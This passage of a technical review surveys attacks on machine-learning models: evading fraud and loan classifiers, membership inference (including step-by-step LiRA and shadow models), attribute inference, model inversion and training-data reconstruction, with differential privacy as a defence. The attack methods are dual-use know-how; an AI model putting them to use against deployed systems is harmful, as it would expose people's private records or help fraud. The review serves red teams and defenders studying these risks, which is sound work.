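| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

*FraudBench* also tried limiting every value to within three standard deviations of the average. This had no effect on the loan results and made the results worse on both sets of payments. The limit could do little because changes of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely push a value past it. Averaging the scores of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network did no better, scoring only 0.030 on the online payments under attack.

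Two of the adversarially trained models in the table did better under attack than the undefended model did when it was not attacked. Niewzwaag and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect. After training against the fast gradient sign method, their transformer had a ROC AUC of 0.90 on honest applications and 0.98 on attacked ones. They attribute this to the model learning to recognise the attack, which shifts the changeable fields by a fixed amount. The unchanged results for good loans show that only the bad loans in the test had been altered, so the model could use the shift to identify bad loans.

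After the same training, the logistic regression model caught 71% of unaltered bad loans and 87% of attacked ones. An attack that uses a linear model's own gradient to make bad loans look good can't increase the number that model catches, so the attacked records were probably made for a different model, such as the undefended one. An applicant who adapted to the retrained model would choose other changes, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how well the defence would hold.

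The protection was also narrow, since models trained on gradient attacks did no better than undefended ones against an attack that set randomly chosen fields to their highest or lowest values. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results. Niewzwaag and colleagues saw the same pattern on loans from a second lender, Prosper.

The money-laundering results are easier to interpret, because the attack still reduced the retrained model's performance. Heijmans and colleagues trained their network against launderers who redirected 20% of their illegal transfers. Even when the launderers redirected 50%, performance fell only about as much as it did under random redirection in the undefended model. Without an attack, PR-AUC changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the researchers trained only one model per collection and condition, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

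### Why the results differ

Success rates are hard to compare across studies because some measure missed transfers, some changed predictions and others a drop in ROC AUC. Comparisons within a study are more useful, since they change one condition and hold the rest fixed. The largest differences come from how much the attacker controls. Taking away the aggregated features reduced FRAUD-RLA's success against a random forest from 75% to 28%, and preventing changes to the company's own features nearly ended the attack on IEEE-CIS. The same restriction gave no protection on the Lending Club loans. An attack's success depends on whether the attacker can change features the model relies on, so a red team has to check this separately for each model.

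Random forests resisted evasion better than neural networks in both studies that made attackers submit whole transactions. This advantage does not extend to all tree ensembles. XGBoost did little better than the neural network in Carminati and colleagues' test, and Cartella and colleagues fooled it every time when they could query it freely.

The size and kind of change allowed can reverse a conclusion even on the same data. In Kireev and colleagues' experiment on the IEEE-CIS payments, an attacker with $10 to spend succeeded nearly half the time by switching the device type or email domain. *FraudBench* found almost no successes on these payments under C2, but its limit on changes ruled out such switches. A thief can easily change an email address but has no particular reason to adjust an amount by a tenth of a standard deviation. The dollar budget is therefore the better guide to the risk,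 although Kireev and colleagues gave their attacker unlimited free queries.

Those free queries probably explain much of the remaining gap between results in laboratories and at banks. Extra knowledge of the detector made little difference to Carminati and colleagues' attacker until the attacker knew everything about it and could test every attempt in advance, which made evasion certain. A thief who has to try payments on the real system gets a card blocked with each mistake. None of these studies combined real frauds, payments that a thief could make and a penalty for every failed attempt, so there is still no good estimate of how often a skilled thief would beat a bank's fraud model.

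## Inferring whether a record was in the training data

Unlike evasion, membership inference leaves the model's decision alone and only asks whether a particular record was in the training data. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, describe it as a test between two hypotheses:

H₀: the record was not in the training data

H₁: the record was in the training data

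The attacker already has the record, sends it to the model, and decides which hypothesis fits the output better.

Learning that a record was in the training data often harms nobody, as when the record is a photograph of a frog. Membership is sensitive when everyone in the training data has the same private trait. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the examples of models trained on patients with HIV or on people in an addiction treatment programme. A bank trains its fraud model on its own customers' payments, so membership mostly reveals that someone banks there. That is less sensitive, though it could help a criminal decide which bank to impersonate.

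### The signal in the loss

A trained model's loss is usually lower on its training records than on new ones. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured the difference for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was only 6.3 percentage points lower on new images than on training images (93.6% versus 99.9%), but its average loss was 71 times as high (0.2272 versus 0.0032).

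The simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold as training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this attack and proved that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested an attack that guesses an image was in the training data if the network's loss on it is low. They used a CIFAR-10 network that was 92% accurate. On an equal mixture of training images and new ones, the attack was right 60% of the time. It should have been most reliable on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, but there it was right only 48% of the time, because some images are so easy that any good network has a low loss on them, whether or not it trained on them. The attack was much better at ruling images out, as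 the 1% with the highest loss were all new.

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, and it can also hide an attack that identifies a few people almost with certainty. Researchers therefore fix a low false positive rate, usually 0.1% or 0.001%, and report the true positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, random guessing would find 0.1% of members, and the loss threshold found none. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also suits European data protection law, where the test is whether an attacker is "reasonably likely" to single someone out.

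### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

To tell whether a loss is unusually low for a particular record, an attacker needs something to compare it with. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced *shadow models*, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, so they can collect its outputs for those records and for others, label the outputs "in" or "out", and train a classifier to tell them apart. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the target's labels, which allows for some labels being harder than others, but not for differences between records with the same label.

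Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, makes a separate comparison for each record:

1. Train many shadow models, typically 256, on random halves of a collection of similar data, so that the record is in the training data of about half of them.
2. Ask each shadow model for p, its confidence in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
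3. Calculate the mean μ and variance σ² of φ for the models that trained on the record, and again for those that didn't.
4. Query the target model, convert its confidence in the same way, and compute the likelihood ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. Flag the record if Λ is above a threshold that gives the desired false positive rate.

N is the height of the normal curve at φ, so Λ measures how much better the output fits a model that trained on the record than one that didn't. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test has a higher true positive rate at a given false positive rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes normal distributions.

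For example, suppose the target gives a record's correct label a confidence of 99%, so φ is 4.6. Shadow models that trained on the record average 5, those that didn't average 2, and both groups have a variance of 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 27, which is good evidence of membership. For an easier record, the two averages might be 5 and 4.8. The same confidence would then give a ratio of 0.94, which is almost no evidence either way.

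Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same networks.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| A 2019 attack with a threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

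The 2019 attack had the lowest average accuracy of the four but found several times as many members as the two above it. LiRA improved on it mainly by fitting normal curves to the converted confidences, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 1.9% to 5.6%. Querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised the figure to 8.4%.

The full attack requires new shadow models for each new batch of candidates. In a version that takes less compute, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the candidates, and flags a record if the target model's confidence on it is much higher than theirs. This version found 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10.

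LiRA also works on tabular data. It found 33.2% of members in a collection of Texas patient records, again at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues put this result in an appendix because they consider the collection too simple to support general conclusions. On Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records with 600 features, Jebreel and Sánchez found 4.5% of members.

### When the model returns only a label

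If a model's owner returns only labels, an attacker can't run LiRA, which needs confidence scores, but can still guess that every correctly classified record was in the training data. If a network correctly classifies 100% of its training images and 92% of new ones, this method flags every member and 92% of non-members, for an average accuracy of 54% across the two groups.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues did better in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) by measuring how much a record has to change before its label changes. Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training records, so members usually have to change more. HopSkipJump and similar evasion attacks can estimate the distance to the boundary. On images, the method did at least as well as the attacks of the time that used confidence scores. For other data, they added random noise to the record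 and counted how often the model still classified it correctly. With 10,000 queries, this came within four percentage points of the score-based attack.

These comparisons predate LiRA. *OSLO* (2024) proposes a label-only attack that needs a single query, and reports that earlier label-only attacks usually require many queries and rarely find many members at low false positive rates. Returning only labels therefore makes it harder to identify members with confidence, but does not guarantee protection.

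### How often an accusation is right

Accusations of membership have the same weakness as fraud alerts, because precision is low when few of the candidates are members. If π is the share of candidates who are members, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table shows what happens when an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% tests 100,000 people.

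| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 50.3% |

An accusation that a record was in the training data is less reliable when a smaller share of the candidates are members. When Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 99.0% of accusations were right if half the candidates were members, 92.0% if one in ten were, and 51.3% if one in a hundred were. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes accusations look far more reliable than they would be against, say, the residents of a city where one person in a thousand attended a certain clinic.

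Researchers disagree about how precise an attack must be to pose a threat. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer require at least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members, because at lower precision anyone the attacker identifies as a member can plausibly deny it. That standard makes sense for an accusation that has to hold up in public, but it is too strict for an insurer who wants to avoid expensive customers. If an attack raises the insurer's estimate of the chance that an applicant has a disease from 1% to 50%, the insurer has learned a great deal. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that moderate precision can still give an attacker targets to investigate further.

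### Stronger attacks since 2025

LiRA tests each record separately. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that one record's membership can be evidence about another's. Suppose a model is very confident about two nearly identical photographs. Training on either one could explain its confidence about both, so once the attacker knows that one was in the training data, there is less reason to think the other was.

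The *cascading* attack by Du and colleagues runs LiRA and accepts only its most confident answers. It then trains new shadow models on data that includes the members found so far and leaves out the non-members, and repeats the process up to ten times. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members found rose from 8.5% to 9.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.6% to 45.4% on CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues also describe a *proxy* attack for someone who must train all the shadow models before seeing the candidate records. It estimates how the target would treat a record it had trained on from how shadow models treat similar records in their own training data.

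Other researchers have tried to avoid shadow models, because training hundreds of copies of a large model is too expensive. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, use an image generator to make similar versions of an image, called neighbours, and compare the target model's confidence on the original with its confidence on the neighbours. If the model is much more confident about the original, that image was probably in its training data.

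They tested the method on 500 images with deliberately wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. On CIFAR-10, their best version found 85.0% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An earlier method that also needed no extra models found 23.4%, and LiRA found 97.0%. The rates are this high because of the wrong labels, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works on ordinary images. The best version needs a copy of the target from early in its training, which an outsider is unlikely to have, so it is mainly useful to owners and red teams checking their own models.

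Membership inference can also work on models that never trained on the sensitive records. Some *tabular foundation models* classify a new record by comparing it with labelled examples that the user supplies with it. *TabPATE* (2026) reports that attackers could infer which records were among those examples, even when they saw only the predicted labels.

### How much well-trained models leak

Many experiments have used models that fit their training data too closely, so Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on models trained more carefully. They first used standard methods against overfitting, such as altering the training images at random and switching off some neurons at each step. They then added *transfer learning* for some models, starting them from a network trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of members that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

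| Data | Original training | Methods against overfitting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| German traffic signs | 0.3% | – | 0.1% |
| Purchase-100 | 4.5% | 0.8% | – |

This protection reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first set of methods and to 97.0% with transfer learning. The largest drop was on Purchase-100, from 94.9% to 93.2%. Across 41 model configurations, LiRA was most successful when a model's loss on new data was many times its loss on training data, and much less successful when the ratio was below 2. A model's owner can check this ratio without running an attack.

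How the owner trains the target also explains why published results differ so much. At the same false positive rate, LiRA identified 15.8% of members on CIFAR-100 in this study, 27.6% in Carlini and colleagues' study and 37.6% in Du and colleagues'.

Jebreel and Sánchez also tested the attack without an advantage that most tests give the attacker. Researchers usually choose the threshold by looking at the target's outputs for known members and non-members, which an outsider can't do. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold with shadow models instead, the attacker could no longer control the false positive rate. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained with methods to reduce overfitting, they aimed for a rate of 0.001% and got an average of 0.033%, with large differences between networks. Precision was then 67% when one candidate in a hundred was a member.

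Jälkö and colleagues found another reason to think published figures are too high. Researchers usually train all their shadow models on random halves of one collection. Any two of these halves share many records, so the models' outputs vary less than they would with fresh data each time. If N is the number of records in each half and N₊ the number in the collection, the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by a factor of about

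1 − N/N₊

which is one half in this case. The two normal curves then look narrower and easier to tell apart. If all the variance came from the choice of data, an attack with a true ROC AUC of 69% would appear to have one of 76%. Some of the variance comes from randomness in training, which this factor doesn't affect, so the real error is probably smaller. Carlini and colleagues and Jebreel and Sánchez both used random halves.

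These results are reassuring about the average record, but an unusual record can be much more exposed. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), cited by Jälkö and colleagues, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr found a case where an attack could detect a single record 99.9% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the average for all records was only 4%. Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training data and found them easier to detect than ordinary ones, especially when they were mislabelled. A network has to memorise such images because it can't classify them by general rules.

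This matters for fraud models because fraudulent payments are rare and often unlike other payments. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that scarce or unbalanced data can bring back the gap in loss that LiRA exploits. A fraud model might therefore leak little about most customers and much more about the few whose payments were fraudulent. All the figures above come from neural networks, but many banks use tree ensembles.

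An owner also can't rely on a single test to identify the exposed records. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random choices made in training. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 records in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Its ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable, so an owner could protect a larger group of top-ranked records. The differences between runs don't make any one model safe, because an attacker only needs to succeed against the model in use.

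### What the attacker needs

The attacker must already have the record, but an employer or insurer may have someone's details and want to know only whether they attended a certain clinic. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that several people may share the details the attacker knows, so the attacker can't be certain who was in the training data unless it covers the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. Their argument is persuasive for a record that contains only age, sex and postcode, but weaker for a long purchase history, which will rarely fit two people.

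The objection is stronger for fraud models. An outsider would need the record's aggregated features and would face the same limits on queries and feedback as a card thief. The more likely attacker is an insider or a business partner who can submit complete records and see the scores.

The attacker also needs data to train the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues tested how closely it must resemble the target's training data, using CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. LiRA did equally well when the shadow models' data had no images in common with the target's. It did less well when the target trained on the CIFAR-10 part and the shadow models on the ImageNet part. Matching the target's network design mattered less. In one test on publicly available networks, using the wrong design reduced the share of members found from 5% to 4%.

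The time needed to train shadow models protects large models more than small ones. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, and seven minutes to train the target. A determined attacker could easily spend 29 hours, and can use the same shadow models to test thousands of records. If the target took a week to train, 256 shadow models would take almost five years on the same equipment.

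### Differential privacy

Methods against overfitting reduce leakage but don't guarantee a limit. *Differential privacy* does, by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D be a set of training data that contains the record, D′ the same data without it, and M a training method that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

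P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. This ε is not the perturbation budget used in tests of evasion, although the two share a symbol.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models for which the attacker would flag the record. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

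TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 2.718 × 0.1% ≈ 0.27% of members. This limit holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or knowledge of the model. The table shows how quickly the limit rises as ε grows.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest precision if 1% of candidates are members |
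|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 7 | 100% (no limit) | 91% |

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the total. Shrinking the gradients limits how much unusual records can influence the model, and the noise hides their remaining influence.

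Both steps reduce accuracy. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a small network with a loose limit on gradients and no noise was 84.0% accurate. Making the limit ten times tighter reduced accuracy to 61.3%. Keeping the loose limit but adding a lot of noise reduced accuracy to 36.9%. These figures date from 2021, and newer training methods may lose less accuracy, but in 2026 Jebreel and Sánchez still described the loss as a barrier to adoption.

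A little noise can be enough to stop known attacks. With a moderate limit and slight noise, the same network was 77.1% accurate and LiRA did no better than chance, although ε was too large to guarantee anything. Rita and colleagues tested DP-SGD and RelaxLoss on their deliberately mislabelled images. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling too low but offers no guarantee. The table gives the share of members LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

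| Data | No defence | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 13.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 91.3% | 78.5% | 4.4% |

DP-SGD was much the better defence, but these rates are far above 0.27%, so ε must have been well over 1.

Owners can use the same reasoning to check a claim of differential privacy, because a successful attack sets a lower bound on ε. If an attack finds 10% of members with 0.1% false positives, ε must be at least ln(100) ≈ 4.6, leaving aside δ and sampling error. Rita and colleagues ran a more careful version of this check on their CIFAR-10 networks. The earlier method without shadow models gave a lower bound of 1.29, their own method gave 1.78, and LiRA gave 2.99. A red team that uses a weak attack will therefore underestimate how much a model leaks.

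The standard guarantee covers one record, but the online banking customers in the fraud experiments averaged about 18 transactions a month. The limit for 18 records together uses 18ε in place of ε, which is far too weak to hide whether a customer was in the data, even with an ε of 1. To hide that, the bank would have to treat all of a customer's transactions as a single record during training, which usually requires more noise. DP-SGD also needs gradients, so a bank that uses a random forest would need a different private training method.

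Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that differential privacy may be unnecessary for models that generalise well, and their results support this for typical records. But differential privacy's guarantee is most valuable for unusual records, and an average over all records can hide the risk to them. An owner with sensitive data should therefore measure leakage from the most exposed records before deciding that ordinary methods of reducing overfitting are enough.

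## Inferring personal attributes, training inputs and group statistics

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record. Attackers use three other kinds of inference attack to try to recover a missing field in someone's record, an input from the training data, or a fact about the training data as a whole.

### Filling in a missing field

In *attribute inference*, the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants to learn one sensitive field. They fill in each possible value, send each version of the record to the model, and use the outputs to guess the true value.

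Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so the model uses both, along with details such as age, height, weight and race. The attacker knows a patient's background and actual dose, and wants to know which variant of a gene the patient has. The attack has four steps:

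1. Complete the record with one possible variant and get the model's predicted dose.
2. Use published figures on the model's errors to calculate how likely the actual dose is, given that prediction.
3. Multiply the result by the share of patients who have that variant.
4. Repeat for the other variants and choose the one with the highest result.

Suppose the model predicts 42, 32 and 22 mg a week for the three variants of VKORC1, with a standard error of 10 mg, and that 36%, 34% and 30% of patients have these variants. If a patient takes 24 mg a week, the probabilities become 12%, 40% and 48%. The attacker therefore guesses the third variant, even though it is the rarest.

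In the real data, always guessing the most common variant of VKORC1 was right for 36% of patients, and the attack was right for up to 58%. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing.

### The imputation objection

Statisticians often fill gaps in records by predicting the missing values from the known ones, which they call *imputation*. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that most attribute inference does the same thing. If a gene affects everyone's dose, an attacker can guess the gene of a patient who was never in the training data. An attacker with enough similar records could make the same guess without the model.

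Two comparisons are needed to show what a model leaks:

- *With and without the model.* An attacker who has the model should guess better than one who has the same background data but no model. Otherwise the model has revealed nothing new.
- *Inside and outside the training data.* The attacker should guess better about people in the training data than about similar people outside it. Otherwise the model has revealed a general pattern, not information about those individuals.

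The warfarin attack was only 3 percentage points more accurate for the 2,644 patients in the training data than for 853 others, so most of its 22-point advantage over guessing also applied to people whose data wasn't used to train the model. A predictor trained directly on the patients' records to identify VKORC1 was about 5 points more accurate than the attack.

Jayaraman and Evans made both comparisons using Texas hospital records. They attacked a neural network trained on data from 50,000 patients to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker saw 10,000 of the training records without the patients' ethnicity and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic. The table shows how many of the attacker's picks were right.

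| Complete records the attacker already had | No model | Queries only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the model. With few records, query access helped only a little, but full access helped much more because the attacker could find the ten neurons whose activity correlated most closely with Hispanic ethnicity. The network had already learned from 50,000 patients, so the attacker needed only enough data to identify these neurons.

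The advantage looks even larger on US census records, where the attacker was looking for Asian people, but it is probably exaggerated. With 500 records, an attacker with full access to the model reached a precision of 82%, compared with 25% for an attacker without it. The attacker without the model had reached 55% with only 50 records, and more data shouldn't make a predictor worse, so the 25% probably came from a badly trained predictor.

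The hospital network revealed a pattern rather than facts about particular patients. Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 Hispanic patients most clearly exposed by the attack and retrained the network, but about 23 of them were still exposed. Against a version trained with differential privacy, the attack's precision was almost the same for patients in the training data (49%) as for others (48%). Because differential privacy protects individual records, it doesn't remove a pattern that thousands of records share.

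In the warfarin study, differential privacy stopped most of the attack when ε was 1 or less. The noise had probably distorted the model's estimate of the gene's effect, which doctors also need. In simulated trials, Fredrikson and colleagues found that private models with an ε of 5 or less increased the risk of death and other serious harm by up to 26% compared with ordinary fixed dosing.

When an insurer guesses a person's ethnicity or illness, the remedy depends on whether the guess came from a leak about individuals or from a general pattern, although that person has no reason to care which. People can protect themselves from a leak about individuals by withholding their data, but only the model's owner can limit what the model reveals about a population.

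### A clearer leak from decision trees

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) reports stronger evidence of leaks about individuals. The researchers attacked two decision trees that users had published on BigML. One was trained on a survey about steak that also asked people whether they had ever cheated on a partner. BigML showed how many training records had reached each leaf. The attacker worked out which leaves fitted a person's known answers, then used these counts to judge whether that person was more likely to have answered "yes" or "no" to the question about cheating.

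The published rates imply that the attack identified 12 of the roughly 57 people who had admitted cheating, with no false accusations. An attacker who could only query the tree made 12 correct accusations and 2 false ones. The other tree came from a survey of 16,127 people that asked about watching pornographic films. With the counts, the attack identified only about 20 of 2,900 people, but again made no false accusations. With queries alone, 61% of its accusations were false.

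Both attacks were much less precise for people outside the training data. A leaf with only one or two people can reveal their answers, so a bank that shares a single tree should remove the counts. The result may not apply to random forests.

### Newer tests on tabular data

Recent studies include these comparisons in their tests. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares each target with an otherwise identical model trained on different data. *DeSIA* (2025), which studies published statistics rather than models, replaces the sensitive field with random values before the attack. These values don't correlate with the other fields, so any success above chance must come from a leak.

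The result also depends on how good the attacker's own data is. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) compares attacks on tabular models to "practical" imputation, which uses the imperfect data a real attacker might have, and to "ideal" imputation, which uses better data. The attacks beat practical imputation in three of the five most vulnerable groups, but ideal imputation did about as well as the attacks in two of those three. A red team should therefore state what data it assumes the attacker has.

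A test without a good baseline can be misleading. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes a reconstruction of the 2010 US census that seemed to reveal people's race and ethnicity, but showed no leak when compared with simply assigning people the majority race and ethnicity.

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on synthetic tables, argues that every improvement in imputation also improves attribute inference. It tests TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from small tables.

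### Reconstructing a face from a name

In *model inversion*, the attacker starts with a label, such as a person's name, and tries to produce an input that the model associates with it. The method resembles a white-box evasion attack, but starts from a blank image instead of a photograph. If p(x) is the model's confidence that image x shows the chosen person, the attacker repeats the step

x ← x + λ · ∇p(x)

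where λ is the step size, until the confidence stops rising.

The three researchers who attacked the survey trees also tried this on face recognition networks trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. They showed online workers each resulting image beside five photographs and asked them to pick out the person or say that the person wasn't there. The workers were right 75% of the time for the simplest network, which had no hidden layers. The images from two networks with hidden layers were blurrier and harder to recognise.

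Each of these images was something like an average of one person's seven training photographs, not a copy of any of them. In the simplest network, this is because each person has one set of pixel weights, and training adds that person's photographs to it and subtracts other people's. The average is recognisable because all seven show the same face, whereas an average of cars, ships and aeroplanes would not look like any of them. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, tried ordinary inversion on a network that separates animals from vehicles, and got only blurred or noisy images.

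Inverting a fraud model would similarly produce a typical fraud rather than a particular customer's payment. Inversion might still help a thief who used it to produce a typical legitimate payment.

Another problem is that deep networks give high confidence to many images that look like noise. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) restricts the search to realistic images by using an image generator trained on public data. But the generator would produce a realistic face even if the model had leaked nothing, so realism isn't evidence of a leak. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the recovered image must pass authentication as the original person. An adversarial image could also pass, so passing doesn't prove that the image looks like the person.

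*LBFTI* (2026) therefore also tests whether its images fool face recognition models that the attack never used. Its attacker needs the victim's *template*, the list of numbers that a recognition system stores to represent a face, and a system that returns a template for any photograph, so a name alone is not enough. The attacker submits many photographs, trains a network to turn the templates back into faces, and gives it the stolen template. The network then reconstructs the face that the victim enrolled, which need not have been in the training data.

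### Inversion through queries

An attacker without the network's weights can estimate the gradient by finite differences. The photographs in the 2015 study had 10,304 pixels, so each step took about 20,600 queries. Attacking the simplest network took about a minute on average, but each of the others would have taken 50 to 80 days. Rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 made the recovered face unrecognisable.

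Rounding is unlikely to stop newer attacks. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes one that needs only labels and works by making small changes to an image and checking when the label changes, much as HopSkipJump does for evasion. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, a guide to the company's testing software, includes an attack that samples random directions and uses far fewer queries than following the confidence directly. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), attacks that use a generator and only query the model can produce better images than equivalent white-box attacks.

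### Recovering actual training images

To recover an actual training image, Haim and colleagues used the network's weights. They relied on a theorem about certain networks that have two labels and have trained for long enough. Apart from their overall scale, the weights θ of such a network come to satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and ∇Φ lists how sensitive the network's output for that image is to each weight. The number λᵢ is the image's contribution, which is zero unless the image is among those closest to the decision boundary. The attacker knows θ and looks for images and contributions that satisfy the equation.

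A trained network's weights can contain enough information to reconstruct its training images, because the formula relating the weights to the images gives one equation per weight. The networks that Haim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 4.1 million weights and biases, while 500 training images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. Their attack recovered dozens of recognisable training images from a network trained on 500.

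The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers trained a simple network for a million passes through its data, starting from very small first-layer weights. They ran the attack 100 times, producing about 100,000 candidate images, and found the best ones by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker can't make that comparison, although many of the failures were obvious noise. Larger training sets made recovery harder, and the attack was much harder to run on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two labels and to 5,000 training images, but left convolutional networks for later work.

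Another method trains a second network to reconstruct training images from a model's weights. Earlier researchers assumed an attacker who knew every training record except one, which is useful for testing a worst case, but few real attackers know so much. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, dropped this assumption. Their attacker knows the weights, the training method, the number of training images and the kind of data, but none of the images. The attacker trains many shadow models on similar data and teaches the second network to recover an image from each model's weights.

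A reconstruction can also match a training image by luck. If one fixed picture is close enough to a share κ of all images to count as a match, it will match at least one of N training images with probability

1 − (1 − κ)ᴺ

With a κ of 2%, that probability is 18% for 10 training images and 55% for 40. Maciazek and Allison therefore also measured how often a reconstruction matched an image from a different training set, and called this the false positive rate. The table shows how often the attack recovered at least one training image when that rate was 1%.

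| Data | 10 training images | 40 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The attack is therefore a serious threat to models trained on a handful of images, but its success falls quickly as the training set grows. All the target models used transfer learning, which reduced membership leakage in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on much larger datasets. On these small training sets, adding enough differential privacy to stop the attack reduced accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

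*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) considers an attacker who tries to recover a table of personal records by running membership inference on every possible record. If a record has ten fields with 100 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Even if there were few enough, false positives could outnumber the real records, because most possible records were not in the training data. Attackers are more likely to succeed if they already know most of a record and only need to infer the rest, which is attribute inference.

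### Learning facts about the whole training set

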